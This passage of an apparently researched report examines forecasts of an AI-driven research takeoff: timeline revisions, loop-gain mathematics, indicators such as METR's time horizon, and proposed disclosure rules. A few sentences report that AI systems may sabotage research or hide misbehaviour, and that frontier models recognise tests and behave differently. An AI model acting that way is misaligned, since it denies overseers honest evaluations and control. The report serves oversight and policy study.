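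| New estimates of other parameters, mostly for task length | About 1 year |

Most of the delay came from improving the forecasting model. A smaller part, 0.6 of a year, came from new measurements, in which task lengths had grown more slowly than the group expected.

The first row includes a plain mistake about diminishing returns. The old model implied that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In Jones's model, a permanent doubling of research effort raises growth only temporarily. If the return to research is 1, the extra effort eventually adds one extra doubling of efficiency, and growth then returns to its old rate. A programming error had also exaggerated how much early AI systems would help.

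The new model also made a runaway less likely. In the old one, once AI did all the research, each doubling of its speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new one, the middle estimate is 1.2 times as long if AI improves only in research taste, meaning its judgement about which experiments to run. In the growth equation dA/dt = k × A^r, those ratios correspond to r values of about 1.5 and 0.7, which are on opposite sides of the threshold. The doublings still got shorter in 38 per cent of the new model's simulations.

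The Guardian reported the new model as an expert's later forecast for AI's possible destruction of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says such coverage contained substantial errors. The change was about five years when measured from the date in the story, but much smaller when measured from Lifland's own median.

### Grading the scenario

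In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions and found that benchmark scores, revenue and other quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to 75 per cent, and in August 2026 their group gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

The grade can be turned into a forecast by stretching the scenario's timeline to match the slower pace. In the scenario, the takeoff begins about 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65 per cent of that pace, it would begin after 32 months and end after 51, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 per cent, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they adjusted the 65 per cent forecast to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

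The results behind the average vary widely. OpenAI's run rate reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, well short of the predicted 85. Task length had grown at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown by the curve on the group's published graph, which contained an error. Naam judges the scenario much more harshly, using data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the scenario's task lengths are 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's.

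Most of the graded predictions also concern a time when AI was contributing little to research. They are a fair test of how well the group foresaw ordinary progress, but they do little to test its forecast of how much feedback will speed that progress up.

### Earlier dates in April 2026

The next forecasts used a milestone called the Automated Coder, which a company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

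This time much of the change came from new data. METR had revised its measurements, and the latest models had continued the faster trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of task length from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also cut the task length that an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years of human work to one, because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him so much. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at four months per doubling, so this change accounts for roughly a third of the shift in his date. The group doubts that any particular task length corresponds to full automation.

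### Extrapolating uplift minus one

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues adopted a method that avoids this difficulty. It extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. The time until full automation of coding is then

doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

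Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from mid-August 2026, uplift would reach 20 in May 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time.

| Assumption changed | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
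| Uplift now is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift doubles every 2 months | 8 | April 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | 25 | September 2028 |

The required uplift was the hardest number to estimate, but it affects the forecast least, because even a large error adds less than one doubling. The present uplift and its doubling time matter more, and Anthropic's staff surveys were the best evidence for both. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

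The group argues that exaggeration by staff would distort the doubling time only if it had grown. This is true if staff exaggerate the amount above 1 by a constant factor. If they instead overstate the whole uplift by a fifth, the true figures are 1.04 and 3.3, and the amount above 1 has grown more than fiftyfold. A small error in the first survey greatly changes the trend when the uplift in that survey is close to 1.

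Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating uplift, revenue and task length all gave about the same date. The same person chose the parameters for all three, however, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but acknowledges it may have been subconsciously biased toward its existing views. The August forecast was only slightly earlier than the one in April.

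### The November update

On 10 November, less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues published a forecast in which they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. With such a system, a company would do better using AI alone than employing the world's best researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only an even chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance in November that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

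The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which implied that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November. By this measure, AI development was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although most other quantities had lagged behind it.

The group used several methods to get a new date.

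| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Old model, keeping only simulations that match METR's findings | February 2027 |
| Steady improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Rising uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

Nearly all of these methods depend on Anthropic's records, its staff's reports or METR's interpretation of both, so an error in that evidence would affect several rows. The February date comes from the model that had just failed to predict the acceleration. The group investigated why it failed but reached no firm conclusion.

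When a measurement is this far from a model's forecast, the measurement may be partly wrong. Suppose METR would report such a large effect 60 per cent of the time if it were real, and 10 per cent of the time if the true effect were smaller. A forecaster who had given the large effect a 4 per cent chance of being real should then raise that to 20 per cent (0.024 / (0.024 + 0.096)). These rates are invented, and the group had other evidence, but a forecaster needs some estimate of the real rates to decide how much to change the forecast.

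Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. Mowshowitz also asks why so many forecasters waited for METR before changing their dates, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. If the forecasters had given those accounts some weight earlier, their dates would have moved more gradually.

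The November dates assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose, but AI forecasters have done badly on political questions like this one. Nardo (2026) finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that most of the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* held up, but most of those about politics and culture did not. If governments or companies decide to slow AI down, a forecast that was right about the technology could still have the wrong year.

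### What other forecasters expected

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a small pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute that asked two groups how likely a threefold acceleration was before 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 8 per cent among 10 "superforecasters" with excellent records on general questions.

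The exact question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR measured effective compute by how much more computing power a team using old algorithms would have needed to match a new model, given about three months to adapt the algorithms.

The test is demanding because the two years have to end before 2029. If progress kept its old pace through 2027, it would have to be five times that pace throughout 2028 to meet the condition. The question doesn't require AI to cause the acceleration, although the forecasters thought a big increase in the growth of physical computing power was unlikely.

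The two groups nearly agreed when they assumed that AI had outdone human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, with the superforecasters' median rising to 18 per cent and the experts' to 20.5. They still disagreed about the consequences of an acceleration. There were so few participants that replacing one or two could have changed either median noticeably, and METR treats the results as only suggestive.

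In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked a wider range of forecasts against 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events that the leaders expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

Todd predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Most forecasters expected models to handle three-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, but they did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about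 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd traces some of these misses to two errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark as a gain of only two points. Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, on which that rise is comparable to one from 10 to 20 per cent.

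The scoring is strong evidence that forecasters underestimated recent progress, but the misses are not independent, since a single faster-than-expected trend could have produced most of them. High benchmark scores also don't show how much of the progress came from feedback loops in AI development. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effects yet on economic growth and employment.

### Why a small error moves the date by years

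Better data would not remove all the instability, because some of it comes from the mathematics. In the growth equation with r above 1, adding up the time that each further gain takes gives the time left until the vertical asymptote:

time left = 1 / ((r − 1) × g)

Here g is the present growth rate. For a quantity that triples every year, g is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. If r is 1.1, the time left is 1 / (0.1 × 1.10), or 9.1 years. The table also shows how long A takes to grow a hundredfold and a millionfold.

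| r | Years to 100-fold | Years to a millionfold | Years to the asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 27 | Never |
| 1 | 4.2 | 13 | Never |
| 1.05 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 18 |
| 1.1 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| 1.2 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

An estimate of 1.1 for r, give or take 0.1, would be very precise compared with the research described so far. Even so, the takeoff could come at any time from four and a half years away onward, or never. The wait depends on how far r exceeds 1, so lowering r from 1.1 to 1.05 halves that excess and doubles the wait.

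Forecasts of nearer levels are much more stable. Across the table, the time to a hundredfold improvement varies only by a factor of two, since feedback has little time to build up. Someone who forecasts when AI will become a superhuman researcher therefore needs to know how far away that level is, because present trends largely determine the date if it is close, while r matters most if it is far away.

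The same equation shows why one report could move so many dates. As A approaches the asymptote, its growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left. If the growth rate rises by a factor f over one year, the time left at the end of that year is 1 / (f − 1) years, whatever the value of r. METR's main estimate of f was 1.9, which would leave 1.1 years. An f of 1.1 would leave ten years, and an f of 2.9 would leave about six months. Both values of f were within the range METR got from other reasonable choices of data and method.

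Cotra also points out that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings leads to superintelligence within a year. The calculation above is naive because METR compared average rates over two periods, whereas the formula requires the rates at the beginning and end of a year. The formula also assumes that feedback caused all of the acceleration and will continue to follow the same equation. A new training method that raised the growth rate once would give the same f without bringing any asymptote closer.

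### Feedback that arrives in steps

As Ord showed, a fixed generation time rules out an asymptote. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows by A² in each six-month generation. If the feedback were continuous, A would become infinite after six months. With discrete generations, A has only doubled by then. It reaches 6 after a year, 42 after eighteen months and about 3.3 million after two and a half years. This is still an explosion, but the continuous equation puts it much too early.

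Rising growth rates are weak evidence of an approaching asymptote. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continues, the quantity will increase about 310-fold within a year but remain finite at every date. Forecasters should therefore ask when AI will reach a stated level, which requires knowing the generation time as well as r.

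The choice of measurement can create an asymptote too. The AI Futures Project reasoned that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so task length must become infinite at some point. It therefore preferred a curve that rises faster than an exponential. With Kokotajlo's December settings, this curve gave a date of 2029 for automated coding. An ordinary exponential gave 2034, or 2030 if task lengths doubled every four months.

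Ord compares task length to the average time a machine runs before it fails. If a machine becomes perfectly reliable, that time becomes infinite, even though its reliability has only risen to 100 per cent. Similarly, an infinite task length would mean that AI could complete every task of the kind METR tests, but it might still be bad at learning from few examples or having original ideas. So even if a curve correctly predicted when task length would become infinite, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive much later.

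Forecasters can test some of these curves on data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several, including a straight line and one that rises to an asymptote, and checks how well each predicts results that weren't used to fit it. Three of the four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Such tests can rule out a curve that fits recent progress badly, but when two curves both fit well, the tests can't show which will hold at capability levels that no AI has reached. Most of the disagreement about dates concerns those levels.

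### Crossing the threshold unnoticed

A loop could also start to run away before anyone notices an acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI research in which a better model makes researchers more productive, but only part of that benefit survives testing and reaches the next model, after a delay. Further progress also gets harder. Burtsev's "recursive reproduction number" is the benefit that survives divided by the rate at which research gets harder, so it is a version of the loop gain.

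Feedback is too weak to see when the loop gain is just above 1. Suppose that rising difficulty alone would shrink a small head start at a rate of 100 per cent a year, and that improvements take six months to feed back. With a loop gain of 1.1, the head start instead grows by between 6 and 7 per cent a year and takes about 11 years to double. Normal variation in spending on chips would easily hide that growth. Making research faster without shortening the six-month delay could not raise the growth above 21 per cent a year, because each trip around the loop multiplies the head start by at most 1.1.

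Feedback can also greatly speed up progress without causing runaway growth. Burtsev simulated five strengths of feedback and recorded when AI reached two levels, one representing general human-level AI and the other superintelligence. The peak gains in the table follow from Burtsev's formula.

| Peak loop gain | Years to human level | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24 | 96 |
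| 0.2 | 21 | 74 |
| 1.1 | 13 | 25 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 11 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Even with a peak gain of 0.2, superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner than without feedback. When the gain peaks at 1.1, it falls below 1 again well before AI reaches human level, but by then progress is far ahead of where it would have been without feedback. A forecaster can therefore be right that AI will greatly speed up research and wrong that progress will run away, or the reverse.

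The dates in the table are not forecasts, because Burtsev set the 24 years to match expert surveys and chose the feedback strengths, which nobody has measured, to produce different outcomes. The equations also assume a fixed ceiling, near which progress becomes almost impossible, so every runaway in the simulations has to end, however strong the feedback. Burtsev accepts that a new method could raise the ceiling and start another runaway. Forecasting how long a takeoff would last would require knowing the height of the ceiling, which the model takes as given.

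The point where loop gain passes 1 is even harder to detect when companies learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a loop gain of 0.7 from their own research and another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Neither company's progress would run away on its own, but the combined gain is 1.1. METR examined only Anthropic, so even a perfect measurement of the feedback inside that company could have missed a runaway across the industry.

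## Indicators that could show a takeoff beginning

Burtsev concludes that fast growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a runaway, so detecting a takeoff early means measuring the parts of the feedback loop.

The loop gain for AI research is the product of the return to research, the extra effort that each capability point brings, and the number of capability points that come from better algorithms. The table shows which part of the loop each indicator gives evidence about. A leading indicator changes before progress speeds up, and a lagging one changes afterwards.

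| Indicator | Part of the loop | Leads or lags | Who has the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of research spending on staff, experiments and AI inference | Growth in effort; effort per capability point | Leads, if managers buy what they expect to work | Companies | Chip prices and fashion also change the shares |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Lags | Companies; outsiders have rough estimates | The result depends on the scale and the baseline design |
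| Research output gained per capability point | Effort per capability point | Changes with the loop | Nobody yet; companies could run trials | Staff misjudge their own speed |
| Time between model generations | Generation time | Lags | Companies; outsiders see only release dates | Marketing and safety tests also affect release dates |
| Share of advances produced by AI | Effort per capability point | Lags | Companies | Ten small speed-ups count for more than one new idea |
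| METR's time horizon (length of task AI can complete) | Effort per capability point, indirectly | Leads | METR, which publishes it | Test tasks are tidier than research |
| Capability growth after removing the effect of compute | Return to research and effort, combined | Lags | Companies | Hiring or one new method looks the same |

Generation time, the delay before improvements feed back into development, limits how fast a runaway can go. Under Burtsev's formula, with a gain of 1.2, a small head start can grow by at most 44 per cent a year if the delay is six months. If the delay is one month, the limit is almost ninefold a year. Release dates are a poor guide to this delay, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. If companies kept their best models to themselves for longer, releases could slow down while the loop sped up.

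### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is the best-known leading indicator. METR finds out how long human experts take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the decline. In simplified form, the success rate on a task that takes a person t hours is

1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and s measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and s is 1, the agent completes 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and a third of 16-hour tasks. If s rises to 2, it completes 80 per cent of four-hour tasks, although its 50 per cent horizon is still 8 hours. Task length is the time a human would need, so the agent may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

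Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the horizon at first doubled about every seven months, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. Extrapolating this trend, they forecast a horizon of several months by mid-2028. The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. Over two years, doubling every three months multiplies the horizon by 256, while Tadepalli's doubling time of 131 days multiplies it by only 48.

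Longer horizons are also harder to measure. To time a three-month task, METR would have to pay several experts for three months each. The horizon also can't show why AI improved, because both more training compute and better algorithms lengthen it.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking AI's progress through four kinds of research work, roughly from easiest to hardest: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas and setting direction. The report, from a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found no benchmarks for the last two. Because evidence about the hardest work may appear only shortly before full automation, the report proposes watching how quickly AI moves from each kind to the next.

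Anthropic has since tested one part of this harder work by comparing its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans half the time, and that Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. If the trend continued, it would be evidence that human judgement will not remain the bottleneck, at least for the kind of decisions Anthropic tested.

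### Two companies with the same benchmark growth

Suppose two companies used to gain 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and now gain 20. If the index rises 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of effective compute, a 20-point gain means effective compute grew 22-fold that year. Company A got there by buying training chips faster. Company B still buys chips at the old rate, but its models have begun to speed up its research. At both companies, staff and experimental compute triple each year, and the return to research is 1.

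| Yearly figures | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the index | 20 points | 20 points |
| Growth in training compute | 7.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 6.6-fold |
| Gain after removing the effect of compute | 7 points | 12 points |
| Growth in research effort, including AI | 3-fold | 6.6-fold |
| Extra research effort per index point | None | 4% |
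| AI inference as a share of research spending | Near zero | 13–26% |
| Loop gain | 0 | 0.25 |

The benchmark can't distinguish the companies, and the time horizon probably couldn't either. Growth in training compute does distinguish them, as does the gain that remains after removing the effect of that growth. But neither figure shows that AI caused company B's progress. A third company that discovered one excellent training method could also improve its algorithms 6.6-fold and gain 12 points without extra compute. Only the measurements of research effort would distinguish it from company B, because its research effort would have grown only threefold and a better model wouldn't have made its researchers any faster.

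Company B's progress has sped up by a third, but its loop gain is only a quarter of what a runaway requires. The 4 per cent figure is the one to watch, because it would have to reach about 15 per cent for a runaway. If it rose to 6 per cent, company B would eventually gain 24 points a year without buying chips any faster. A chip shortage would also reveal the difference between the two companies. If training compute only doubled each year at both, company A's gain would fall to about 12 points a year and company B's to about 16.

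It would be harder to tell the companies apart with real measurements, because METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and the acceleration in this example is only 1.33 times.

### OpenAI's hundredfold increase

*GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of a new family of models, reports that the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding inference (running models that write code for its staff) had grown 100-fold over the previous six months. OpenAI did not publish the share itself. It must have started at 1 per cent or less, because it can't exceed 100 per cent, but it could have started far lower and still be small.

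The table converts three possible starting shares into loop gains. The calculation uses Cunningham and colleagues' spending method, with its factor of 0.15 to 0.3, and a return to research of 1. It counts compute as the whole research budget. If staff accounted for a third of spending, the gains would be a third lower.

| Share at the start | Share six months later | Implied loop gain |
|---|---|---|
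| 0.01% | 1% | 0.01–0.02 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.1–0.2 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 0.5–1.0 |

The same disclosure is therefore consistent with both a feedback loop that has little effect and one that is about to run away. If OpenAI had published the two percentages and not just their ratio, outsiders could have ruled out most of this range.

The increase is still good evidence that OpenAI's managers came to value AI labour much more, because compute was scarce and they could have used it for experiments. But the increase doesn't mean that research sped up by anything like 100-fold. If the share rose from 0.1 to 10 per cent and OpenAI added this compute without reducing its other uses, its total research compute rose by only about 11 per cent. Managers may also have overestimated what the agents would achieve.

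OpenAI cautions that such figures "do not measure research progress on their own". The number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) used by its staff's AI agents rose about 22-fold over the same six months, much less than the share of compute did. The two figures may cover different teams, and newer models may need more compute per token.

For a more direct measure, OpenAI tested its models on tasks taken from its own research, such as debugging and speeding up training. The new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 57.9 per cent, compared with 41.7 per cent for its predecessor. A cheaper model, Terra, scored almost as well overall and beat Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model, by 14.5 per cent to 9.7 per cent. So the model that does best on a general test may not contribute most to a particular kind of research.

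OpenAI also says Sol autonomously made several improvements to the efficiency of its systems. That is evidence about the share of advances produced by AI, but calculating the share would require a list of all advances, including those made by people. In its safety report on the same models, OpenAI states that none of them reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The threshold concerns what a model can do, so wider use of existing models could strengthen the feedback loop without any model reaching it.

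### What researchers want companies to measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics. Companies already have most of the data for some of them, such as the number of researchers and the share of research spending that goes on compute. Others need new tools, such as software that classifies what researchers are doing on their screens and reports how much time they spend writing code, designing experiments or checking AI's work. A large shift in their time from doing research to directing AI would be strong evidence of automation.

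Trials can also compare how people alone, AI alone and mixed teams perform on the same tasks. If mixed teams stopped outperforming AI alone, people would no longer be improving the results on those tasks. Such trials are expensive, and their results depend on how skilled the people are and how they work with the AI.

The number of researchers is a limited indicator because it might not fall until most of a takeoff has passed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect that it could stay high or even rise as automation advances, as long as AI still needs people for a few tasks.

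Several of their metrics concern human oversight, such as how often AI-generated work has defects and how often AI systems try to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour. The defect rate also helps show how strong the feedback loop is, because producing far more AI-written code might not strengthen the loop if most of the additional code failed review.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for fewer numbers, chosen to fill gaps in the loop-gain calculation. They mainly want data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside companies, how research spending is divided, and how much AI contributes, measured directly by, for example, its share of technical advances. Few spending figures are available, but they cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs.

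A company unwilling to publish that breakdown could instead publish its total research spending and an index of the prices it pays. If spending rises fourfold while prices fall by a fifth, research effort has risen fivefold. Ordinary price indexes would not work, because the price of compute falls quickly while researchers' pay does not.

More data may not end the disagreement. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected rapid progress and people who expected a plateau could both explain away contrary evidence. When AI struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expected a plateau saw a lack of general intelligence, while those who expected rapid progress blamed poor software that someone would soon fix. When AI automated more tasks, those who expected rapid progress thought this would speed up the automation of the rest, while those who expected a plateau thought AI had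 merely done the easy ones.

Forecasters could make such evidence more useful by stating their expectations in advance. Someone who predicts a plateau could specify how much the research effort needed for each additional capability point will rise over the next year. If it rose much more than predicted, they could still blame a temporary effect, but others could weigh the failed prediction against that explanation.

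### Slow recovery as a warning sign

Ecologists have looked for warnings that don't require measuring each part of a system. A healthy lake usually clears soon after a storm washes fertiliser into it. A lake near the point where it would stay murky clears more slowly, because the processes that restore it have weakened. Its fluctuations then tend to grow, and each measurement is more like the one before, a similarity statisticians call autocorrelation. Fermi's neutron count also took longer to level off as the pile approached the critical point.

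Burtsev's equations imply that a head start in AI research would similarly fade more slowly as the loop gain approaches 1. In the earlier example, where improvements took six months to feed back, half of a small head start would disappear in about eight months if there were no feedback. This would take 2.3 years at a loop gain of 0.6 and ten years at 0.9. At a gain of 1, part of the head start would never disappear.

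These recovery times are too long for the available data. In quarterly measurements of AI progress, the autocorrelation (how closely each deviation from the trend resembles the last) would be about 0.93 at a gain of 0.6 and 0.98 at a gain of 0.9. With five years of data, the standard error on the 0.93 figure is about 0.08, which is larger than the difference between the two. Reducing the error to half that difference would take about 45 years of data.

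It is also unclear what counts as a deviation in AI capability. A lake has a normal state to return to, but AI capability keeps rising, so the forecaster first has to choose a trend to measure deviations from. A straight line and a gentle curve can both fit the past data but leave quite different deviations. New training methods and larger data centres also disturb the trend at irregular intervals, by amounts outsiders don't know.

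Warning signals can also give false alarms, as the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012. Researchers had often tested these signals on historical records chosen because they ended in a collapse. But some systems collapse through bad luck without having moved closer to a threshold. If a fish population crashes after several bad years in a row, the steady decline can look like slow recovery. Boettiger and Hastings simulated such chance collapses and found that common warning signals gave too many false alarms. They compared choosing records this way to the prosecutor's fallacy, in which someone confuses the chance of seeing the evidence if a suspect is innocent with the chance that the suspect is innocent given the evidence.

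Testing a signal only on technologies that took off would not show how often it gives false alarms. Even a fairly good signal would mostly give false alarms if takeoffs were rare. Suppose 5 of 100 periods of rapid progress lead to a takeoff, and a signal appears in 4of those 5 and in 19 of the other 95. Only 4 of its 23 alarms would be correct. Ecologists can avoid selection bias by repeating an experiment in many tanks or ponds, but researchers can't repeat the development of the AI industry.

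### Gaming and secrecy

Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate the indicators. For example, a high share of AI-produced advances may impress investors, while a low share may keep regulators away. Toner and colleagues warn that companies may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investment. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect companies to advertise strong benchmark results and leave out weak ones.

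A company could easily change some indicators without changing its research. It could relabel inference used for coding as product testing, count one advance as ten, or delay calling a new model a new generation. Algorithmic efficiency is harder to fake if an auditor can train models with the old and new methods and compare them, though the company could suggest a benchmark that favours the new method. An auditor could also check that the compute reported for training, experiments, internal inference and customers adds up to what the company's chips can supply.

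Models can also distort the results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently. Records of ordinary work are less vulnerable to this than special tests, but they reveal more about a company's methods.

Companies have a legitimate reason for confidentiality, since details of a successful research process could help rivals copy it. One compromise is to give regulators the full figures and publish only an industry average. But an average can hide a takeoff at one company. If one of five equally fast companies doubles its pace and the other four don't change, the average rises by only 20 per cent. Regulators would need each company's figures and a measure of how much the companies learn from one another, because together they could have a loop gain above 1 even if none of them did alone.

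### Disclosure rules

Most of what outsiders know about automated AI research comes from voluntary disclosures like OpenAI's. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, argue that mandatory reporting rules, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and laws in California and New York, either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI or don't specify which indicators to report. Toner and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion about the EU and Californian rules, adding that the EU's AI Act may not apply to models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

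Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on three subjects: how likely a runaway is, whether one has begun, and whether people still control the research. Reports on the likelihood of a runaway would include the division of research spending. Reports on whether one has begun would include AI's share of research contributions and the growth of algorithmic efficiency. The reports would go to governments and outside auditors, and the requirements would be strongest for the companies whose AI is best at AI research.

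A legal duty could also reduce what governments learn. Some people at the Georgetown workshop who had worked in government said companies were often willing to share information informally. Strict rules might lead companies to have lawyers review everything first, and could fix a list of indicators in law just before better ones appeared. Toner and colleagues therefore include informal requests, voluntary partnerships and whistleblower protection among the options.

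Reports would have to be frequent to be useful in a fast takeoff. Chan, Winter and colleagues work through a case in which AI does all the research and nothing else limits progress. Software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first annual report would arrive after almost four doublings. The ninth doubling, at about 17 months, would take only two weeks. In this calculation, infinitely many doublings fit into less than 19 months, before the second annual report is due at 24 months. Real bottlenecks would slow this down.

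Quarterly reports would give more warning, but companies would still need time to compile them and regulators would need time to read them. Chan, Winter and colleagues also suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside AI companies. They compare this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear power plants. A resident inspector could see a change in the pace of research without waiting for the next report.
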